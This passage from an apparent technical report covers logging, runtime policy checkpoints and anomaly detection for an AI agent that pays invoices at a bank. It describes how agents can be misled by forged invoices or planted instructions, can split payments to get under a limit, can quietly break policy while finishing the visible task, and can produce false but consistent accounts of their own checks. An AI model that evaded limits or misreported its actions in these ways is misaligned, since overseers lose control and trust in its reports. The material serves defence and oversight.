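The gateway should save its record of a payment request to permanent storage before it releases the payment. If it releases the payment first and then crashes, the record may be lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much this wait slows recording on one computer. With four workers running, a typical record took about 0.14 milliseconds when the program left it in temporary memory and 16 milliseconds when it waited for permanent storage. Waiting also cut capacity from about 27,000 records per second to about 240. That could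 be too slow for card payments, but it is fast enough for an agent that pays a few dozen invoices a day.

The gateway should then record the outcome separately. If it crashes between the two entries, it will find a request without an outcome when it restarts. It should look for the payment in the ledger before it tries again.

NIST's control for logging failures, which CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces, calls for an alert to named staff and lets the organisation decide what else to do. Options include a full or partial shutdown, a backup log, and overwriting the oldest records. Overwriting is a bad choice for agent logs, because an agent stuck in a loop could fill the log and erase the evidence of how the loop began.

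Whether the agent should continue depends on what it is about to do. These responses are illustrative:

| Action | If the main log fails | If the backup log fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Continue with the backup log | Continue for 15 minutes, then stop |
| Change a supplier record or create a payment | Continue with the backup log | Stop at once |
| Release a fraud hold on a customer's card | Continue with the backup log | Hand the work to the fallback process |

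The bank loses little by stopping the invoice agent, because a supplier can usually wait a few hours for payment. Customers whose cards don't work need help immediately, so the bank must have the backup log and the fallback process ready. If records are lost anyway, Zhao advises auditors to treat the affected actions as undecidable, since a missing approval record does not prove that nobody approved the action, and to report the lost log as a separate fault.

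### Customer data, secrets and suspicious-activity reports

Even the invoice agent's records contain personal data, such as the names and account numbers of sole traders. EU data protection law requires a bank to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them, which is difficult if the data are in a log that nobody can change.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that decides field by field what may enter the permanent log. For example, the log can store whether a payee is on the approved list instead of the payee's name. The system hashes the full original request before removing anything, so an auditor who later obtains the original can check it against the log. Redaction rules need testing, since one early rule in this system preserved the identifier it was supposed to remove.

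OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, which lets an investigator retrieve an account number that redaction alone would remove. The bank should encrypt that store and add a hash of the content to the reference in the permanent log. A team that does not administer the store should hold the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system in which each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events receives three keys.

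When the retention period ends, the bank can delete the encrypted content or destroy its key. The chain remains valid because it contains only the hash. There are two complications:

- Beshane warns that hashing does not hide values that are easy to guess. Anyone with a list of suppliers' account numbers could hash each one and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content.
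- If the bank derives individual keys from a shared key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, it must also destroy or replace the shared key. They leave open whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law, partly because the remaining details may still identify someone.

Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log, even in encrypted form. In Kodathala's design, the agent's request contains only a label for the password, and the gateway inserts the real password after approving the call.

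Suspicious-activity reports need stricter separation. US law prohibits a bank from revealing that it has filed one, and EU law similarly bans tipping off customers. If an agent drafts these reports, its prompts and outputs belong in a restricted store with its own keys. The general log should not label the session "suspicious-activity report" next to a customer's name, because that label alone could reveal that a report exists.

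Whenever someone reads a session in the sensitive store, the bank should also log the person, the session and the reason, in a place that readers of the store cannot alter. Opening one flagged session is a normal part of a reviewer's job, but the bank should ask an employee who opens 500 customers' sessions in an afternoon to explain why.

### How long to keep each record

Keeping everything forever is a legal risk in itself. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing too much information about deletion requests in its logs. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) recommends basing retention on the time limits for insurance notices and lawsuits. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply to the invoice agent, so its bank might choose the following illustrative periods and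 adjust them to national law:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and supplier changes, with authority and approval | 7 years | Accounting and tax rules |
| Model inputs, outputs and written reasoning | 3 years | Disputes with suppliers |
| Sessions that only read data | 1 year | Fraud that comes to light late |
| Technical traces for fixing faults | 30 days | Little use afterwards |
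| Hashes and anchors | As long as the oldest record they protect | Verification |

If the invoice is an accounting record, the bank keeps it in its accounting system for the longer period, and the audit record can refer to it there.

After an incident, a legal hold suspends scheduled deletion of anything that may serve as evidence. The hold must also cover the encryption keys, because destroying a key makes the record unreadable. It should be limited to relevant records, unlike in *NovaFabric* (2026), a recording system for agents, where a single active hold delays every deletion in the registry. For the €9,400 payment, the bank could hold all sessions that involved the same supplier or the same version of the agent since its last known correct payment, and let other records expire as planned.

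### How much storage the invoice agent needs

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. This estimate assumes that the agent pays 40 invoices a day on 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, and that each invoice produces 12 log entries and six calls to the language model. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event in their prototype, and the estimate uses four times that, about 2 kilobytes, to allow for the bank's additional fields.

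| Item | Assumed size per invoice | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 12 × 2 kB | 0.24 GB |
| Model inputs and outputs | 6 × 30 kB | 1.8 GB |
| Copy of the invoice | 300 kB | 3 GB |
| Total | About 500 kB | About 5 GB |

The bank would need about 15 GB a year to store three copies of its records, or 105 GB to keep seven years of them. The size of the model's inputs is the least certain part of this estimate, because agent programs often resend the whole conversation at each step, which makes long sessions grow quickly. Even if the inputs were ten times larger, one copy of a year's records would take only about 21 GB.

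## How is a policy breach caught before the action takes effect?

A bank can catch a policy breach before the action takes effect by placing a program between the agent and the system that carries out its decisions. The program checks each tool call against written rules and releases the call only if the rules permit it. The gateway that writes the audit records is a natural place for this program because the agent's calls already pass through it. Rule checks are fast and predictable, and they suit limits on amounts, payees and approvals. They do not detect a forged invoice or a harmful series of steps that no rule covers.

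### What happens at the checkpoint

When the invoice agent's model outputs a request to pay a supplier €9,000, no money has moved yet. The gateway then takes these steps:

1. It intercepts the request and holds it.
2. It identifies the agent from the credentials attached to the request, and confirms that the agent is on the bank's register and not under suspension.
3. It retrieves the rules for this agent and this kind of action, such as the payment mandate.
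4. It compares the request with the rules and decides whether to release it, refuse it or hold it for a person.
5. It records the decision and the reasons, and only then acts on it.

The gateway has to forward exactly the request it checked. If the agent could still change the account number after the check, an approved payment could go to anyone.

The gateway also needs facts that the agent cannot invent. *NOMOS* (2026), a research system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, relies only on tool results and the user's messages, not on the model's own statements. If the invoice agent's output says that a clerk approved a change, a checkpoint built this way looks for the approval in the approval system. *ActGov* (2026) converts the context of a call into structured values before applying any rule, so it checks amounts and identifiers rather than free text. *VeriGuard* (2025)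 uses a language model to extract the inputs for its policy code. This is more flexible, but correct code will reach the wrong decision if the model misreads an input. A payment request already has separate fields for the amount and the account, so the invoice agent's checkpoint doesn't need a model to extract them.

Rules can also conflict. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, applies absolute prohibitions before ordinary rules and prevents a broad permission from overriding a restriction on one task. Likewise, a temporary ban on paying a supplier under investigation should override the invoice agent's general permission to pay existing suppliers.

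### Why the rules sit outside the model

A program that compares 12,000 with the €10,000 limit gives the same result whatever the invoice contains. If the bank instead wrote the limit into the agent's standing instructions, the model would receive it as text, along with everything else it reads. An invoice might contain the sentence "the usual limit does not apply to this supplier", and the model might act on it.

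When an agent breaks a written instruction, the bank may not notice. *NOMOS* describes a typical failure in which the agent completes the visible task but violates the policy on the way, and the tool carries out the forbidden call without an error. The clerk who asked the invoice agent to pay the morning's invoices would see only that it had paid them all.

Some rules also depend on information the model does not have. The agent has access to the payments it has made in the current session, but not to those another copy of it made an hour ago.

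Instructions are useful alongside the checkpoint. *Sapien* (2026), another enforcement system, shows the agent the policy in force so that it can plan permitted steps. A refusal may also bring an agent back to the user's task after a malicious document has misled it. However, an agent that knows the single-payment limit may split an invoice into smaller payments to get around it, as in the earlier example. The bank can prevent this with a rule that adds up all payments against the same invoice before applying the limit.

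### The sixth payment of the day

Suppose the invoice agent proposes six payments of €9,000 in one day. One copy of the agent proposes four in a morning session, and a second copy, working under the same mandate, proposes two in the afternoon. All figures are illustrative.

| Payment | Session's total if paid | Day's total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, morning | €9,000 | €9,000 | Release |
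| 2, morning | €18,000 | €18,000 | Release |
| 3, morning | €27,000 | €27,000 | Release |
| 4, morning | €36,000 | €36,000 | Release |
| 5, afternoon | €9,000 | €45,000 | Release |
| 6, afternoon | €18,000 | €54,000 | Refuse |

Each payment is below the €10,000 limit, and neither session comes near €50,000. The sixth payment breaches the daily limit only if the checkpoint adds up the payments from both sessions and both copies. It therefore needs state, meaning information that it keeps from one request to the next. In plain pseudocode, the rule could look like this:

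```
decide(request):
    agent = owner of the credentials on the request
    if agent is not on the register, or is suspended: REFUSE
    mandate = current mandate for this agent
    if the supplier is not an existing supplier: REFUSE
    if amount <= 0 or amount > 10,000: REFUSE

    lock the mandate's daily total
        if daily total + amount > 50,000: REFUSE
        add amount to the daily total
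    unlock
    RELEASE

for each request to create a payment:
    result = decide(request)
    save the request, rule versions, daily total and result
    if result is RELEASE:
        send the payment
        if the payment system rejects it:
            subtract amount from the daily total
        if the payment system does not answer:
            leave the total alone until the ledger is checked
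```

The lock allows only one request at a time to read and change the total. Without it, if the total were €36,000, both copies of the agent could propose a €9,000 payment at the same moment. Each check would read €36,000, calculate €45,000 and release the payment, and the bank would have paid €54,000.

The total covers the whole mandate rather than a single agent's login, because otherwise starting a second copy of the agent would double the limit. If the total resets at midnight, the agents can pay €50,000 at 23:55 and another €50,000 at 00:05. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would prevent this.

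Other rules depend on the order of events. *Sapien* turns a policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and updates the state after each tool call. For the invoice agent, a change to a supplier's account number could lead to a state where the only permitted next step is for a clerk to phone the supplier. Payment would be permitted again once the clerk had recorded the call.

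The refused sixth payment counts as a policy breach even if the cause is harmless, such as six genuine invoices falling due together. A clerk can pay the last one under their own authority or leave it until the next day. Whether to suspend the agent for the attempt is a separate decision.

### SAFR, a design from Singapore

The most detailed design for such a checkpoint in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and industry published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the moment when an agent in live use proposes to act. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight companies that helped develop SAFR: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

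Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components:

- Agent identity links each proposed action to a registered agent, and checks that link before anything else.
- The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from its own policies, regulation, product terms and users' mandates.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
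- The audit log is a tamper-evident record of every decision, to which the system can only add entries.

The components exchange a single structured record, the governance envelope. It contains the agent's intended action, the reason for it, and the supporting evidence. For the €9,400 payment, the envelope would hold the amount and the new account number, the agent's reason for preferring the number on the invoice, and the invoice as evidence.

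SAFR separates generic controls from controls specific to AI, according to Boksic (2026) in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, an article on the website of a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between systems. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, produce a definite result. AI-specific controls assess things such as the quality of the evidence, and often produce only a probability. The daily limit on the invoice agent is a generic control, while a check on whether one emailed invoice is good enough evidence for a new account number would be AI-specific.

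Five factors influence the outcome: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is under regulation, and how new or unusual it is. A bank might apply the four outcomes to the invoice agent as follows (the examples are illustrative):

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | Pay €9,000 to a supplier whose details have not changed |
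| Observe | The action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring | Correct a supplier's postal address |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | Change a supplier's account number |
| Deny | The action does not happen | Pay €12,000 |

"Observe" suits actions the bank can easily undo. It is a poor choice for a doubtful payment, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the flag.

Escalation needs a deadline and a record. According to the white paper Boksic quotes, escalation today is often just an email alert or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline or record. For example, the invoice agent's bank could let a payment lapse if nobody approves it within four hours. If a person approves it in time, the checkpoint should apply the rules again, since other payments may have used up the daily limit by then.

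The envelope includes the agent's own account of its tool calls and checks, so an attacker who manipulates the agent could make it produce a false but consistent account. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges this weakness. The remedy is to compare the envelope with the gateway's records.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the framework. A bank can build it into the agent, which then produces a governance record before each action, or use a gateway that intercepts calls from existing agents. The gateway is safer for an agent that makes payments because it does not depend on the agent to submit its actions for checking. But the gateway receives only the calls, so the bank would still need the agent to supply its reasons.

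MAS reports that industry members have applied SAFR in three areas, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Agents carry out routine payment and treasury transactions within set mandates, review documents and produce structured assessments in wealth management, and draft client engagement material within approved limits on content. This suggests the design is workable, but does not show how many breaches SAFR stops or how much legitimate work it delays.

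MAS has since made the framework easier to test by releasing an open-source reference implementation (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). The next phase will deal with customers' agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* describes a planned "know your agent" protocol through which a bank would learn an agent's identity, whom it represents and what authority it has. The bank could then give the agent its own secure channel instead of letting it log in as the customer.

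### SAFR is not supervisory guidance

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR does not set or anticipate regulatory guidance or supervisory expectations. MAS's expectations are in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which it issued in final form on 7 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, financial institutions should meet some of these expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful.

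Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS later shaped its discussions with the firms it supervises. This forecast is reasonable, though the 2027 consultation should give a better indication. The article also compares the checkpoint to four-eyes approval, in which a second person must agree to a transaction, except that code does the checking.

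### How well do rule checks work in tests?

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to delete a file outside its own folder, the program asks the user first. The researchers tested the rules on agents that run code, simulated household robots and self-driving vehicles. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of the code cases and stopped all the hazardous robot actions. The checks took milliseconds.

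Writing good rules proved harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. A bank that uses a language model to draft its rules should therefore check especially carefully for missing rules.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls according to where their data came from. One model plans the task from the user's request without seeing any untrusted documents, and another reads the documents but cannot call tools. A program tracks the origin of every value and checks it against a policy before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees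 in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The difference roughly measures how much work is lost by using CaMeL, but not how many calls it wrongly blocks, since its plans can also fail for other reasons.

Blocking a forbidden action can sometimes raise an agent's task success rate as well as prevent a breach. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added small code checks on tool arguments and database contents to an agent in a test where the tools accepted forbidden calls. The test judged success by the final state of the database, and some forbidden changes made the task impossible to complete correctly unless they were blocked.

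Speed is unlikely to be a problem for fixed rules. *NOMOS* decides in microseconds because it doesn't call a language model. Saving the audit record to permanent storage takes far longer.

None of these experiments used a real bank's payments, so a bank has to measure for itself how often a rule blocks legitimate work. It can do this by first running a new rule without enforcing it. If the invoice agent handled 800 genuine invoices in a month and the rule would have stopped 24 of them, it would wrongly block 3%, or about one extra invoice for the clerks each working day (these figures are also illustrative).

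### Vague and faulty policies

Policies written for employees often depend on judgement. "Refer unusual payments to a manager" is clear enough for an experienced clerk, but a program needs a definition. The bank might define a payment as unusual if it is more than twice the average payment to that supplier over the past year. That rule would flag some ordinary payments, such as an annual insurance premium, and miss a false invoice for a typical amount.

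A language model could apply the vague wording instead. *NOMOS* describes an earlier system, PolicyGuard, that turns policy documents into a checklist for each tool and uses a language model to check against it. Such a checker handles vague language better, but a misleading document could influence both the checker and the agent. The bank can limit this risk by allowing the checker to refuse or escalate a request, but never to release one that a fixed rule forbids.

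Precise rules can be wrong as well. *NOMOS* warns that a program that enforces a policy without judgement will enforce its defects exactly as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct, and recommends mutation tests and scenarios written by independent people. In a mutation test, someone deliberately introduces an error into a rule, for instance by changing the limit from €10,000 to €100,000, to see whether the bank's tests detect the change.

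### False data in a valid request

In the earlier example of the €9,000 payment, the supplier database already held the fraudster's account number when the agent looked it up. Every rule in the pseudocode would have passed the payment, because the supplier existed, the amount was within both limits, and the account matched the one on file.

A rule can help only if it uses a fact that the fraudster does not control. Since October 2025, EU law has required payment providers in the euro area to offer a check on whether a payee's name matches the account number. The invoice agent's bank could hold any payment that fails this check. A fraudster who opened an account under a nearly identical company name might still pass, so phoning the supplier remains the better way to check a new account number.

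### Permitted actions that do harm together

The €9,400 payment involved updating a supplier record and paying a supplier, both of which the agent was allowed to do. Together, these actions let anyone who could send a convincing invoice choose where the money went.

A rule that allows payments only to the account number in the supplier record would let this payment through, because the agent had just copied the invoice's number into that record. The checkpoint therefore has to trace the number back through the update to the invoice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a rule language that can trace data in this way, even when it passes from one agent to another. The language could therefore cover a case in which a sub-agent updates the record and the invoice agent makes the payment.

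Someone still has to think of a harmful combination before writing a rule against it. An agent with 12 operations can perform them in 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 sequences of three, counting repetitions, and most of these are harmless. Removing an operation is usually easier than writing rules for every sequence that includes it. If only clerks can change account numbers, the invoice agent cannot redirect a payment in this way. The bank has to rely on anomaly scores to catch harmful sequences that remain possible and that nobody foresaw.

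## How is an anomaly score computed from a sequence of tool calls?

The simplest anomaly score reflects how often each tool call followed another in the agent's past sessions, so a session with rare steps scores high. It ignores the contents of the calls, so a payment to a fraudster's account can look normal. More elaborate methods also use the calls' arguments and results. They do better in tests, but those tests did not use sessions from real banks.

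### How surprising is each step?

The bank counts how often each tool call followed another in the audit trails of past sessions that it believes were harmless. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026), a paper on analysing event data, estimates the probability that call B follows call A in the usual way, by dividing the number of times B followed A by the number of times any call followed A. Suppose the invoice agent has read 10,000 invoices. It looked up the supplier next 9,000 times and changed the supplier's bank details next 20 times, so these steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.002. (All figures about the agent are illustrative.) A table of such probabilities is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one.

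The surprisal of a step is −ln p, where p is its probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A step that always happens has a surprisal of 0, and rarer steps have higher values. The score of a session is the average over its n transitions from one call to the next:

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

| Session | Probabilities | Surprisals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice, look up supplier, match purchase order, create payment | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.105, 0.223, 0.105 | 0.14 |
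| Read invoice, change supplier's bank details, create payment | 0.002, 0.05 | 6.215, 2.996 | 4.6 |

The second session stands out even if the rules permit each of its calls. A bank can convert such scores to a scale from 0 to 1, for instance by using the share of past normal sessions that scored lower. On that scale, the 0.21 in the audit record of the €9,000 payment would mean that 21% of past normal sessions were less unusual.

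Averaging can hide a problem in a long session. If the agent made the same two rare transitions among 18 ordinary ones, the score would fall from 4.6 to about 0.6. The bank should therefore also record the highest surprisal of any single step.

A transition that has never occurred has a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids this by adding one to every count. For an agent with 12 operations and two ways for a session to end, a step never seen in 10,000 visits gets a probability of 1/10,014 and a surprisal of 9.2. With only 100 visits, the probability is 1/114 and the surprisal is 4.7. The lower score is reasonable because the bank has less evidence that the step is rare.

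Another limitation of the chain is that each call's probability depends only on the call before it. The step from changing bank details to paying therefore gets the same probability whether or not the agent first obtained a clerk's approval. A second-order chain, which uses the previous two calls, would distinguish these cases, but with 12 operations it needs 12 times as many probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between the two chains with a standard statistical test that weighs the better fit against the extra parameters.

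### A normal sequence with the wrong account number

Suppose the agent reads a forged invoice, looks up the supplier, matches the purchase order and pays the account on the invoice instead of the one on file. The score is again 0.14, because the chain uses only the names of the calls, and these are the same as in the ordinary session and in the same order. The fraudulent account number is an argument to the payment call, so it doesn't affect the score.

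Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content of tool calls improves detection. He trained detectors to separate normal sessions from attacked ones, mainly on RAS-Eval, a public benchmark in which agents handle calendars, files, databases and web searches. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A detector given only metadata, such as tool names and the length of each response, scored 0.64. It scored 0.917 when also given the content of arguments and responses.

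Even with content included, the detector caught only 37% of attacks that changed just the input to a tool, compared with 87% of those that changed both inputs and outputs. The 37% figure is rough because the test contained only 57 input-only attacks, but these attacks are the closest match to a wrong account number. The detector represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Replacing one value changes the embedding only slightly, and account numbers have no meaning that would distinguish a supplier's from a fraudster's.

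Comparing the values within a session is more useful. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities to calculate the surprisal (improbability) of each value a tool returns, first given only the tool's description and then given everything earlier in the session as well. If the supplier lookup returns an account ending 7716, the value has low surprisal in the first calculation because it has the right format. It may have high surprisal in the second if the invoice gave an account ending 3058. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a bank that buys its model from a supplier may not have.

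If the fraudster has already put his number into the supplier database, there is no conflict to find. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, concludes that a wrong but plausible value cannot be detected from a session's data alone. Only an outside check, such as the phone call to the supplier, can expose it. An attacker can also keep a harmful session close to the agent's normal behaviour, so a low score does not prove that a session is harmless.

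### Learning from normal sessions

A bank usually has thousands of normal sessions and few known attacks, so it helps if a detector can learn from normal sessions alone. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with behaviour templates. It reads a gateway's log, works out which tool calls depend on others, and records these dependencies in a provenance graph. It then splits each past session into short units that recur, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a clinic, for example, the log might show that knee pain and arm pain lead to a referral to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks a condition.

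For the invoice agent, a useful condition would be that every payment goes to the account that the supplier lookup returned. The condition has to express that two values match. A list of values that worked before, like the list of symptoms, would not be enough, because each supplier has its own account.

One of the two agents in the main test does similar work to the invoice agent: it submits purchase requests for an imaginary car manufacturer after checking the category, budget and purchasing method. Half of its 300 abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but inconsistent content. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis detected 93% of the abnormal sessions, while the same model on its own detected 49%. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 93% and 76%.

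The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 (94%) of the 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers had planted. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. This test is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show how many normal sessions TraceAegis would flag.

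*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. After training on normal sessions, the network rebuilds similar sessions well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. A second part of the network measures how well the steps fit the task. For instance, if a clerk asks the invoice agent to correct a postal address, a payment would fit poorly even if its steps are in the usual order.

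Advani reports results as F1, which combines recall (the share of anomalies the detector catches) and precision (the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous). A perfect detector scores 1. The rebuilding error alone reached 0.75, the fit with the task alone 0.82, and the two together 0.92. An earlier attempt averaged the embeddings of all steps and applied standard methods for finding outliers, but it never exceeded 0.69 because the average diluted the odd steps, much as it does with surprisal. Trajectory Guard has a milder version of this problem. It compresses every session to the same size, so its F1 falls from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

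### Learning from known attacks and faults

Zavrak's detectors learn from labelled examples of normal and attacked sessions. Standard methods based on decision trees reached an AUROC of up to 0.975, better than neural networks designed for graphs on the same embeddings, although he had expected the links between calls to help. Most of the signal came from the content, so a bank could begin with the simpler methods. In a separate test, a network reached 0.80 when trained with a tenth of the labels and 0.94 with all of them.

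A bank would have to find or create those labels. It could write test cases based on frauds that criminals have tried on its clerks, though these would not cover attacks that work only on agents. Zavrak's detectors also need the complete session, so they could find a fraudulent payment only after it had gone out.

A score for a whole session does not show which step went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*TrajAD*, 2026) trained a small language model to also identify the first faulty step. They took normal sessions from existing collections, introduced an error at a chosen step and had another language model continue from there. The errors included wrong tool calls, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished.

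TrajAD reached an F1 of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without the training. It identified and described the exact faulty step in 54% of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10%. The description matters because models often guessed the right step without recognising the fault. When the researchers left one type of task out of training, detection on that type barely declined, but the share of faults it located fell from 53% to 38%. A bank that wants to know which change to reverse would therefore need training examples similar to its own agent's work.

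### Scoring an unfinished session

A score can stop a payment only if it is ready before the payment goes out. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) update a risk score after every step. Their program learns from past sessions, each labelled only as a success or a failure, and estimates the chance that the current session will fail soon. They tested it on four public collections of agent sessions, including web browsing, customer service and command-line work. With the alarm set to flag about 10% of successful sessions, it caught 56% to 93% of the failures, depending on the collection.

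The comparison included DeepLog and LogBERT, two older methods that use a neural network to estimate how likely each event is and average the surprisal. They caught only 8% to 56% of failures at the same false-alarm target. Two other baselines caught 81% to 100% on three of the collections. All the baselines raised their alerts just before the sessions ended, which would be too late for a bank if the payment had already gone through.

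PrefixGuard predicts whether a task will fail, not whether the agent will break a rule or help a fraudster. Huang and colleagues found that 21 of 265 successful retail sessions broke at least one of five rules, such as one on where a refund may go. A forged invoice is even harder to learn from, because paying it counts as a success until the real supplier complains.

Dubey's monitor needs no failures for training. It learns from healthy sessions to predict the next step's data, including the agent's text, its choice of tools and the tools' results, and treats a large prediction error as surprise. A slow change may never produce one large error, so the monitor adds up small ones with a method called CUSUM:

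running total = max(0, previous total + surprise − allowance)

If each step's surprise is 1.2 and the allowance is 0.5, the total rises by 0.7 with each step and reaches 7 after ten, even though no single step looks alarming. When behaviour returns to normal, the total falls back towards zero.

This memory helps most in long sessions. When at least nine steps remained after the problem began, the monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler method that checks each step separately. The advantage was only 9 points when three or fewer steps remained. The invoice agent makes only a few tool calls per invoice, so a running total would have little time to build up.

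### A language model as judge

The bank can also give the session to a second language model and ask whether anything looks wrong. This needs no training data, and the model can use general knowledge, such as that companies rarely change banks twice in a week. In Advani's tests, some language models slightly outperformed his own detector, Trajectory Guard, with Gemini Flash 1.5 reaching an F1 of 0.95. The models he used through a supplier took 557 to 735 milliseconds per session, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard, but both are fast enough for the invoice agent.

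Other tests were less favourable. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted failures no better than a simple statistical method. Dubey had assumed that a judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases, but when he measured Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. Advani's test contained steps that plainly did not belong, which are easier to recognise than an early sign that a task will fail, and this probably explains part of the difference.

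Judges and statistical monitors can complement each other. In Dubey's test, the judge caught every case in which an agent abandoned its goal. It caught only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results, all of which the monitor caught. Most of the judges in these tests are older models. A current model may do better, but a bank would still have to measure its detection rate.

### What each method needs

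| Method | Training data and labels | What it must see | When it scores | Harmless sessions flagged in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | Normal sessions, no labels | Names of calls | After each call | 10% target (DeepLog and LogBERT) |
| Behaviour templates (TraceAegis) | Normal sessions, no labels | Calls, arguments and results | On a completed sequence | 6–7% |
| Autoencoder (Advani) | Normal sessions and their tasks; some anomalies to set the cut-off | Task and steps | 32 ms per session | 4–10% |
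| Content classifier (Zavrak) | Normal and attacked sessions, labelled | Calls, arguments and results | After the session | 7–27% with tree methods |
| Trained verifier (TrajAD) | Normal and faulty sessions, with the faulty step labelled | Steps and the agent's written reasoning | Every few steps | Not reported |
| Failure warning (Huang and colleagues) | Past sessions, labelled as success or failure | Messages, calls and results | After each step | 10% target |
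| Prediction-error monitor (Dubey) | Healthy sessions from the same set-up, no labels | Text, tools and results | Under 1 ms per step | 17% in one comparison |
| Language model as judge | None | Whatever the bank shows it | Often more than half a second per check | 5% in Dubey's test |

The rates for TraceAegis (in the procurement test, with its two best language models) and for the autoencoder are calculated from the published precision and recall. The tests used different data and cut-offs, so the column can't be used to rank the methods. At a rate of 7%, an agent that handles 40 invoices a day would cause about three false alarms a day. The bank can reduce that number by raising the cut-off, but it would then miss more attacks.

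None of these methods uses data from inside the agent's model. Zavrak describes another detector, MindGuard, that reads the model's internal attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the input affects the output. A bank can use this approach only if it runs the model itself.

Fixed checks can catch some faults without an anomaly score. Dubey compared his monitor with checks that recalculated a stated total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy sessions, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. He had written the checks after looking at failures in the same set, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new sessions, again without a false alarm. The invoice agent's bank should likewise use a fixed rule to compare the account on a payment with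 the one on file.

### How test design inflates results

Many of the anomalies in these tests are artificial. Advani had OpenAI's GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal sessions. In one session, a telecoms agent arranging roaming and phone upgrades suddenly searched for new applications to download. A fraudster has good reason to choose steps that fit the task, so he would be harder to catch. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and adds two outside collections, on which his detector caught 86% and 92% of anomalies. Those collections contained no normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

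A detector can also learn an accidental difference between normal sessions and attacks. In RAS-Eval, the normal sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted one, glm-4-flash, so Zavrak's detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing style. He found that the model behind a session could not be identified from the metadata, but he could not rule out that it could be identified from the text.

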